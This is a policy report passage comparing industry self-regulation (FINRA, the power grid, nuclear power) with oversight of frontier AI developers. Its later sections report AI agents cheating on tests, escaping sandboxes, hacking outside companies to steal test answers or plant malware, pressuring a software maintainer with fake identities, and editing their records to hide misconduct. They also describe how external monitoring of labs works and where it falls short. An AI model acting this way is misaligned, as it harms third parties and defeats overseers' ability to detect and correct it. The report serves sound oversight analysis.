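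AI developers have already withdrawn some of their own commitments, and they will face the same range of harms. Attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon would probably be the easiest to share information about, since hardly anyone thinks a company should provide such help. But a terrorist and a vaccine researcher may ask very similar questions, and companies can't use a list of fingerprints to detect a dangerous question phrased in a new way.

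## Does government supervision make an industry body work? Brokers and the power grid

FINRA, the model for several plans to oversee frontier AI, has powers that the social media bodies lack. Stockbrokers have to join it, it can expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules. Yet even under the SEC's supervision, FINRA and its predecessor missed collusion among dealers and two enormous frauds. The power grid allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because Congress made the industry body's standards compulsory only after a huge blackout in 2003. Utilities can no longer ignore those standards, but the industry took ten years to write one on a danger that federal investigators had pointed out.

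### How FINRA works

A firm that buys or sells securities for the public must belong to a registered securities association. FINRA is the only one for the industry as a whole, so more than 3,300 firms must join it, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors. Expulsion is a severe penalty because a broker that FINRA expels can't deal with the public, whereas a company that left Responsible Care could go on selling chemicals. A federal appeals court rejected one firm owner's argument that FINRA had no power over someone who had never registered with it, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

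Members pay for FINRA through fees. It also imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. That is about 6% of the $1.3 billion budget that Thomas reports, and FINRA limits what it may spend fine money on, so it doesn't need to fine members to pay its staff.

FINRA lists 22 seats on its board: ten for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and FINRA reserves three of those seven seats for small firms, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objects in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors arrive after long careers in the securities industry. PIABA's members earn their living from claims against brokers, but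 the objection is fair, since a retired executive with no business ties left may still see things as the industry does.

FINRA's examiners visit each firm every one, two or four years, depending on how risky they think it is. They also investigate complaints and tips. Each year in the late 2000s, they completed more than 2,100 routine examinations and about 5,000 investigations of specific concerns, according to a review that FINRA (2009) published after the Madoff fraud.

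SEC staff check whether FINRA's proposed rules are consistent with securities law and approve or reject them. According to Thomas, the SEC rarely uses its power to rewrite the rules itself. A separate SEC group inspects FINRA's operations and sometimes reexamines a broker to see what FINRA's examiners missed.

### How Nasdaq dealers kept prices apart

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. A dealer buys shares at one price, sells them at a slightly higher one and keeps the difference, or spread. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. If they all avoided odd eighths, such as $20⅛, the spread could never fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would lose $250 to the spread instead of $125.

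In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined the quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, although traders in similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges used the full range of eighths. Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion, in which competitors avoid undercutting one another without an explicit agreement.

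When newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest stocks began using odd eighths almost immediately, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. The dealers' defenders offered more innocent explanations for the earlier pattern, such as a natural preference for round numbers, but a harmless habit would probably not have disappeared so quickly.

The SEC concluded in a 1996 report that the NASD had not properly investigated signs of the practice and that dealers had too much influence over the association. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and it moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary. The SEC also made dealers display customers' orders when those orders offered better prices than the dealers' own quotes.

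Supervision therefore did more to correct the problem than to find it. The SEC had overseen the NASD for half a century, but two professors drew attention to the problem by studying a record of price quotes. The SEC could then force changes that the dealers were unlikely to make on their own.

### The Stanford and Madoff frauds

Allen Stanford's companies sold investors certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave the NASD credible information that the certificates might be a fraud. The most detailed information came in a five-page letter from the SEC's Fort Worth office in July 2005, which called the bank's steady returns "too good to be true" and explained why its stated investments could not have produced them.

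The NASD's Dallas staff cut their investigation short, partly because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities under federal law. They fined Stanford's firm $10,000 for its advertising. At the time of the letter, the firm's customers were known to hold about $1.5 billion of the certificates. FINRA did not start investigating whether the certificates were a fraud until January 2008, and its senior managers did not see the letter until that December. When the SEC shut down the scheme in February 2009, investors had about $7.2 billion in it.

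FINRA's reviewers blamed the delay on several weaknesses in its procedures. For example, FINRA had no database that let an examiner see all the complaints about a firm, so no one there knew about all the warnings. Staff also had no rule for when an allegation was serious enough to pass to headquarters. The SEC's part in the case is just as troubling, because the scheme continued for three and a half years after its own office had explained the probable fraud in writing.

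Bernard Madoff was harder for FINRA to catch. He ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate, on a separate floor from the brokerage it did regulate. FINRA or the NASD had examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The firm told examiners that it did no advisory work and had no customer accounts. The reviewers found no sign that a whistleblower or the SEC had ever warned FINRA about the fraud.

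But FINRA could have found out that the firm was lying about its business. In 2006 the SEC made Madoff's firm register as an investment adviser. The firm's details went into a database that FINRA operated under contract, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to those entries. The examiners also noticed large, regular payments from Madoff to a related brokerage that brought in investors, but did not fully investigate the payments. The reviewers criticized FINRA's "virtual total reliance" on data that its members supplied.

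The reviewers' main recommendation was that Congress let FINRA regulate investment advisers too. All four were public governors of FINRA, so they were asking for more power for their own organization. That authority might have helped, but the SEC already had it and still missed Madoff's fraud. Consultants who repeated parts of the SEC's examinations of his firm found that examiners had not checked its trading volume against an independent source, and that doing so would probably have exposed the fictitious trades (SEC, 2009).

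### How often misconduct ends a career

Scandals show how a regulator can fail, but not how well it handles ordinary cases. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides better evidence on ordinary cases, using FINRA's public records to follow every US financial adviser, including stockbrokers, from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the share exceeded 15% at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

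About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. An early draft by Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. That would leave about 72% of offenders in the industry a year later, because half kept their jobs and another 22% found new ones. The draft also found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

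FINRA should not necessarily have barred all of them, because the study counts settled customer complaints, and a firm may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it. Egan and colleagues also had no comparable industry without a supervised body, so they can't say how much worse advisers would behave without one. Still, customers would be wrong to assume that FINRA keeps repeat offenders out of the industry.

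FINRA now expels far fewer firms and bars fewer people than it used to. The table compares yearly averages from FINRA's 2009 review with averages calculated from its *Key Statistics*.

| Yearly average | 2004–2008 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 | 3.8 |
| Individuals barred | 433 | 220 |
| Individuals suspended | 396 | 340 |
| Fines | $97.4 million | $80.4 million, including disgorged profits |
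| Money returned to customers | $105 million | $26 million |

The number of firms fell by about a third between 2008 and 2022, which explains only part of the drop in expulsions. It doesn't explain why FINRA bars half as many people, because the number of representatives FINRA oversees fell only slightly, from about 665,000 at the end of 2008 to almost 640,000 in 2025, according to FINRA (2026) for the later figure.

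The decline seems to have continued in 2025. A law firm counted 23% fewer formal actions than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who defends firms in such cases, attributes the trend partly to a strong stock market and to FINRA settling more problems informally, in the same outlet's *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Both explanations are plausible, since customers complain less when they are making money. Rubin also cites a falling number of representatives, but FINRA's figures show a 5% increase since 2021. The statistics leave out informal settlements, so they can't show whether FINRA has become more lenient or its members more honest.

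Punishing a determined firm can also take years. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In 2022 a hearing panel ordered it to stop. FINRA later said Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times and charged customers over $4 million, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. When FINRA tried to expel the firm quickly, an appeals court ruled that the SEC had to review the decision first.

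### The power grid before and after 2005

In 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, American utilities founded the reliability council that later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council wrote standards for keeping the grid stable, but following them was voluntary.

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realize how serious the network's problems were. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force from both countries found that companies had broken several of the council's standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

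Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, NERC still writes and enforces the standards, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can ask for new ones. The first 83 enforceable standards took effect in June 2007. Utilities now had to keep trees clear of major lines, for example, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida's largest utility agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

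It is hard to tell how much safer this made the grid. No blackout as large as the one in 2003 occurred in the next 15 years of enforceable standards, but such blackouts are rare. The two largest in the Northeast, in 1965 and 2003, were 38 years apart. If blackouts that large happen at random about once every 38 years, a 15-year period has roughly a two-in-three chance of passing without one, even if the grid is no safer.

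The record on smaller failures is less flattering. In September 2011 the loss of one power line in Arizona led to a blackout for 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Investigators from FERC and NERC found that operators had planned poorly for the loss and could not see enough of what was happening on neighboring networks. The 2003 task force had described similar weaknesses. Under the new law, the government could punish a utility that broke a planning standard, but it could not ensure that the utility's engineers had anticipated every problem.

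A different problem was how long it took to adopt binding standards for cold weather. In February 2011 a freeze disabled many power stations in Texas, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter. NERC published voluntary advice instead of a binding standard. In 2021 a longer freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. FERC approved the first enforceable cold-weather standards that August. They took effect in April 2023, a few months after another winter storm had forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off customers.

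Penalties were no use here because no one had written the rule. NERC's standards normally need a large majority in an industry vote, and plant owners would have had to pay for the extra protection. FERC can't write a standard itself, but in 2011 it could have ordered NERC to propose one. NERC also has no authority over gas wells and pipelines, which froze and left some power stations without fuel. FINRA's authority over Madoff had a similar gap.

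The power grid is the clearest example of what a legal mandate can change. Utilities could break a standard without penalty until 2007, when they could first be fined heavily for it. The threat of a fine gave them a reason to comply even when it was expensive. The remaining failures came mostly from dangers that the standards did not cover or that operators misjudged.

### The constitutional challenge

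Companies in conflict with such bodies have challenged them under the private nondelegation doctrine. In a 2025 case about telephone subsidies, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's approval of a private body's recommendations satisfies the doctrine, "regardless of how freely given", according to Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). Courts disagree more about enforcement. In April 2026 a federal judge rejected most of Alpine's case against FINRA because the SEC closely supervises FINRA. The firm will appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. In June an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Duncan (2026), ruled against the enforcement powers of the body that polices horse racing, because it can investigate, fine and sue without an agency's permission. Another appeals court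 has upheld the law that gives the body its powers. As of September, the Supreme Court had not said whether it would settle the disagreement. If the Court requires an agency to approve each investigation or penalty in advance, supervised bodies will lose some of the speed that their supporters value.

### What supervision adds and what it can't supply

Government supervision stops members from leaving an industry body. The SEC's program for investment banks was voluntary, and would have been stronger if firms couldn't quit. Supervision also makes penalties credible and lets the government block rules that serve only the industry. The supervising agency has less power when the industry proposes no rules, unless the agency can write them itself, as the SEC can but FERC can't.

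An agency that gains authority over the body inspecting an industry still sees much of that industry through the body's reports, so it may share the same blind spots. Stanford's case also suggests that when two organizations are responsible for the same firm, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The SEC's letter gave the NASD a detailed explanation of the fraud, but neither stopped it for years.

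Supervision also does not guarantee that anyone works hard. In 2021 GAO found that the SEC's measures of its FINRA oversight did not show whether its reviews were achieving their purpose, and recommended better ones (InvestmentNews, *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, 2021). The SEC adopted new measures in 2022 and says it has met its goals. One goal concerns how often FINRA agrees to correct the problems the SEC finds. This is an improvement, but the SEC could meet the goal by finding only problems that FINRA is happy to correct.

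Outsiders can't judge whether that has happened. The SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programs from 2021 to 2023, but the auditors' public report leaves out the findings because the SEC considers them sensitive. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published weakness could help a dishonest broker, but it means the public has to trust the SEC much as the SEC has to trust FINRA.

More diligent examiners would have checked members' claims against independent sources. They could have compared Madoff's supposed trades with outside records, as the SEC's consultants later did. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more accurate when other people repeated their measurements. An agency can require such checks, but, like the FAA, it needs enough skilled staff to carry them out.

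Detailed public records can partly make up for examiners who don't look hard enough, because they give outsiders a chance to notice what an industry body and its government supervisor have missed. Christie and Schultz needed only price quotes to expose a practice that the NASD had failed to stop, and Egan and colleagues used FINRA's own records to count repeat offenders. Researchers can't do the same with the nuclear industry's secret grades or the SEC's unpublished findings.

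## Does frontier AI meet the conditions under which self-regulation worked?

Frontier AI meets some of the conditions that helped self-regulation in older industries, but lacks those that helped most in nuclear power. The US government has shown that it can force a model off the market, and developers have had plenty of small failures to learn from. But no one can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, developers compete fiercely, and insurers put hardly any pressure on them. The table compares frontier AI with the older cases on seven conditions.

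| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure safety | Factory pollution in Gujarat after the audit reform | Boeing's MCAS software | Partly met: they can measure cheating by AI agents, but not the risk of a catastrophe |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Nuclear power after Three Mile Island; chemicals after Bhopal | Coal ash | Partly met, through politics more than lost business |
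| All the relevant companies are inside | INPO; FINRA | EU disinformation code | Not met |
| Caution doesn't cost a company customers | Nuclear utilities | Boeing; offshore drilling | Not met |
| A capable government backstop exists | NRC at Peach Bottom; SEC and the Nasdaq dealers | SEC's program for investment banks | Partly met: strong powers, few public rules for using them |
| Small failures lead to repairs before a large one | Nuclear power after 1979, for the most part | MCAS; cold weather and the power grid | Partly met: many warnings, but companies noticed some of them late |
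| Insurers or investors add pressure | Nuclear utilities' joint insurer | Banks before 2008 | Hardly met |

### Measuring safety from outside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has probably come closest to inspecting a frontier developer from outside. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there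 were one.

A finding like this can go out of date quickly. If models are safe mainly because they can't do very much, the next ones may not be. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen examples, left out of Anthropic's public report, that made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

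METR has since gained much better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace and nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. But readers of METR's reports don't get the same access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even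 people who have seen all of it may disagree about what it means.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but disagrees about whether they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR considers plausible. Judging its own threshold gives Anthropic an advantage similar to that of a bank that rates the risk of its own loans, because the bank's supervisor finds it hard to prove a borderline estimate wrong.

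Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check at all, arguing that it has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors' authority comes from law. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but METR's published reviews suggest that it can still be critical. In May METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

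Cheating by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) is much easier to measure. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test runs agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they fool the scoring system or cross a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

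In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large show that developers can reduce cheating, and that an outsider can tell which developers have done so. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train their models on them.

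A different test gives a different ranking, though. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In its cybersecurity tests, which ran each model 475 times, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The differences among the OpenAI models could easily be chance. AISI's results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because AISI used different tasks and tested older models than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, but a regulator would have to decide which test to rely on.

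Neither test comes close to measuring catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need about three million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that an agent does something disastrous less than once in a million tasks, and the result would hold only if the agent behaved in the tests as it does in real use. AI could deal with cheating by following the example of Gujarat, where a second team repeated the measurements and reports became more accurate. Catastrophic risk is closer to the case of MCAS, where the FAA depended on Boeing's account of a danger it could not analyze on its own.

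The best reason for optimism is that developers are disclosing more than they have to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several embarrassing admissions in Anthropic's August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Boeing volunteered nothing comparable about MCAS. But Anthropic could stop making these disclosures at any time.

### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

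The agent incidents of summer 2026 are the first real test of whether one AI developer's failure harms the others. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a sandbox, or isolated test environment. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. After reading the disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another.

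In August AISI reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Then it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German wiki and used it as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) notes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did.

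Politicians treated the incidents as a problem with the whole industry. *AISN #79* reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). At the end of September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI". METR's president submitted written testimony on OpenAI's attack and on patterns across developers (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The White House accord, which Trump signed the day before the hearing, covers both companies that had reported an incident and companies that had not.

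Commercial damage is harder to find. After Three Mile Island and the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government also shut down other companies' operations. No developer seems to have had to withdraw a model because of another developer's incident that summer. OpenAI released a new flagship in November, and Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares to the public. The closest case to a shared loss came in June, before the incidents, when the government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 spread to OpenAI.

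AI developers therefore look more like chemical companies after Bhopal than nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island in 1979. They share a reputation, which gives them a reason to reassure the public together, but so far they have not lost enough from one another's mistakes to want to inspect one another. A single disaster could change this quickly, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear utilities, which had not inspected one another before the accident.

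The incidents also give some reason for hope. Anthropic found its own break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, whereas a stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 prompted no such check at Three Mile Island. If developers routinely searched their records whenever a competitor reported a failure, they would have one of the main benefits of INPO without the organization. But this depends on companies choosing to report their failures. Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins if the companies had kept quiet. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification and so benefits from this argument, but Moody's point about the German wiki suggests that silence is a real possibility.

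### Companies outside the accord

The accord's six signatories include the makers of the strongest American models, but none had to pass a safety test to join. The two worst cheating rates Gray Swan found belong to models from xAI and Google, which both signed. In the startup's public contest in November, the easiest of 24 models to trick into misbehaving was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, made by Nvidia, another signatory. Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of attempts on it, compared with 0.3% on the hardest model. The White House gathered the signatories, and they did not join to hide poor records, so this isn't adverse selection. But customers still can't treat a signature as a sign of quality, just as they couldn't rely on membership in Responsible Care, whose members were often dirtier than companies outside it.

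Companies also differ in how much outside assessment they accept. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the danger of agents running out of control inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI and Nvidia did not. Four competitors accepted the same outside assessor, which is more than most industries did before a disaster and could be the start of an INPO-like scheme.

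Chinese developers are a bigger gap because their best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading American ones. If American companies agreed to hold back a dangerous ability, a Chinese model might have it soon afterwards. Once people have copied a model, its developer can't recall it, and users can retrain it to weaken its safeguards.

Thomas thinks foreign companies can't be full members of an American industry body. Foreign staff can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of an American model. Instead, Thomas would make cloud providers and other companies that deploy a foreign model responsible for meeting the rules. A public registry would list the open-weight models that had passed. This would cover business use, which Thomas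 expects to account for most of the volume and much of the risk. But someone planning an attack could download an unlisted model and run it privately.

INPO and FINRA included all the relevant companies, whereas the accord looks more like the EU's disinformation code, which could not keep Twitter from leaving. The strongest reply to this concern is that very few companies matter yet. Thomas would set the membership threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations used in training, and says that only a handful of models now exceed it. If the worst risks appear first in the largest models, a small club could catch them early. It would then have some months to prepare defenses before similar models became available elsewhere, which is useful but much less than preventing the harm.

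### The cost of caution

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages dangerous abilities. The promise was to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if Anthropic could not adequately show that the risks were under control. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later listed this change among several that seemed to contradict the company's warnings about AI. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

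Amodei's wider defense is a strategy that Anthropic calls the "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise standards for everyone by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and Amodei argues that this works far better at the frontier. A company that paused alone would lose that influence. Calvin's list also included Anthropic's remark after the accord, "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled better.

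The argument may be right, but it would justify keeping up with competitors at almost any level of risk. It also suggests that even a company that wants to be careful won't promise to stop alone. In September Amodei called on all frontier developers to pace their work together, with evaluators inside each company to check that they did. This is consistent with dropping the unilateral promise, since a joint slowdown would not put any one company behind. However, the accord that followed did not include a joint slowdown.

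Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, does not accept all of Amodei's defense and calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" that has taken bold stands at substantial sacrifice but still has an inadequate safety culture. Mowshowitz's verdict depends on how hard the safety problems are. If they mainly need competent work by people who care about the result, Anthropic could probably manage it. If they are much harder, the outlook is grim whichever company leads, and giving up the promise to stop was a serious loss because stopping might be the only safe choice.

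Nuclear utilities rarely faced this choice, because they hardly competed for customers. AI developers are more like the oil companies that would not let competitors' engineers onto their rigs. Anthropic made its redactions because it too feared helping competitors. Competition therefore reduces what outsiders can see, as well as how cautious companies can be without falling behind.

Amodei can point to evidence on the other side. Anthropic delayed its Mythos model, refuses to sell to companies based in China and uses unusually strict filters against biological weapons. Amodei says these choices were commercially costly. Competition can also reward some kinds of safety, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, says developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their agents from taking unauthorized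 actions (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). But he adds that the companies still can't prevent these actions.

Similarly, Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, which cost companies money, but not pollution. Even without being told to, AI developers will probably reduce the failures that annoy customers, but customers have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

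### The government backstop

The US government has the power to stop a developer. June's export controls made Anthropic disable Fable 5, and OpenAI soon gave way to similar pressure. By contrast, more than two years passed between INPO's first warnings about Peach Bottom and the NRC's order to close the plant. Two of the leading AI developers gave way much faster, which suggests that voluntary schemes can have a credible threat behind them.

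No one outside the government can tell what would make it act again. Thomas says that the government lifted both restrictions through informal negotiations and that neither side now seems to think this improvised approach works. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House also chose not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. A threat improves a company's behavior most when the company knows what will trigger it. Nuclear operators could read the NRC's rules, but an AI developer that doesn't know the rules may put its effort into good relations with officials.

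The government's technical expertise is also separate from its regulatory power. Most of its skill in testing AI models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which OpenAI and Thomas both regard as the natural core of a future regulator. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and doesn't regulate. If CAISI found that a model was dangerous, another part of government would have to act. CAISI also works on technical standards, international coordination and assessments of foreign models, so not all of its staff are available to test American ones. Thomas would move the testing of new models into a separate supervisor and leave CAISI's other work where it is.

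CAISI may also lack the resources for the job, as some of the Standards Authority's planners fear, but the obvious alternatives have weaknesses too. The SEC has long supervised industry bodies, but Thomas says it lacks both the technical knowledge and the secure facilities to test a model for biological or cyber threats.

Good testers can also cause accidents. AISI is probably the most experienced government evaluator, but in the test that went wrong, it deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. It also misconfigured some of the instructions and had no system for watching the agents in real time. General network monitoring caught the problem. To its credit, AISI then published a detailed account, which a regulator worried about its reputation might not have done.

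If the government relied on CAISI as it is, the outcome might resemble the SEC's program for investment banks, in which a small staff saw many of Bear Stearns's problems but did not make the bank change. Supporters of the current approach could answer that the White House has already intervened in AI before a disaster, which the SEC did not do in banking. But the White House used a tool meant for controlling exports, and Thomas describes government action since June as episodic and reactive. Peach Bottom improved because INPO kept up the pressure for years and the NRC was ready to act on what INPO found. METR can provide some of that persistence, but it has no regulator like the NRC to report to.

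### Small failures as warnings

AI developers have had more small failures to study than many industries get before their first disaster. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' wishes. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped and engaged in some form of deception. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents acted outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

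A warning helps only if someone notices it, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard this was. In July the company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 records of test runs and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of records that also involved internet access, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR. It found a fourth break-in there, which had happened in January. The company then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This search was impressively thorough, but the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the company now relies on Claude to look for its own misconduct.

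Experts disagree about what the incidents mean. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds people mostly responsible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Stokel-Walker. In Anthropic's four cases, a contractor had accidentally connected a test to the internet, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. On this view, the remedy is better-run tests, and the incidents are weak evidence of what future models will do. Hobbhahn is more worried because agents from several developers took similar unauthorized routes.

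The evidence partly supports both. Human mistakes made the break-ins possible, but some of AISI's agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Anthropic's own account also changed. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later withdrew the letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents about earlier models.

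Boeing had also recorded a danger in the MAX and not acted on it before the crashes. Anthropic responded much sooner, after incidents that caused limited damage, and it asked METR for an independent review. Its response is the strongest evidence that AI developers can learn as nuclear operators did after 1979. But Anthropic had kept using models with known faults, and it changed its practices only after those models had broken into other companies.

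AI agents can also conceal their own misconduct, a difficulty the older industries did not have. When the software maintainer challenged the Mythos agent, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The corroding steel at Davis-Besse was hard to see, but it did not change its appearance when inspected. If more capable agents get better at hiding what they do, reported incidents could fall while the danger grows, and a low count would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for reactors or aircraft.

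### Insurers and investors

The nuclear utilities' joint insurer could use INPO's grades to charge careful operators less. Nothing similar exists for frontier AI, partly because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks, as Freedman and Hadfield point out. Published cheating rates might help an insurer price a policy for deleted files or a broken database, since it could compare the rates with real claims, but they wouldn't help it price a policy for a disaster that has never happened.

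Investors will soon become more important, because by late October Anthropic had filed with the SEC to sell shares to the public. A listed company must tell shareholders about serious risks to its business, and they can sue if it misleads them. Once listed, Anthropic will therefore have a new reason to describe its incidents accurately. Researchers will also be able to use share prices to measure how much one developer's accident costs the others, as Barnett and King did for chemicals.

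But shareholders may not want more caution. Like banks' shareholders before 2008, an AI developer's investors could gain from a risky early release while the public bore most of the danger. Anthropic's plan to go public soon after a summer of break-ins suggests it did not expect investors to be very alarmed. The break-ins did little lasting damage, though, so investors may have judged them correctly.

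Insurance could improve faster than the present market suggests. Utilities jointly own their nuclear insurer, and six rich developers could set up something similar without waiting for commercial insurers to understand the risks. They would then have a financial reason to watch one another. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because an AI insurer could read METR's unredacted evidence without keeping copies, as the nuclear insurer does with INPO's grades. Setting each company's premium would be harder, because METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers can study the same evidence and still be unsure what it means.
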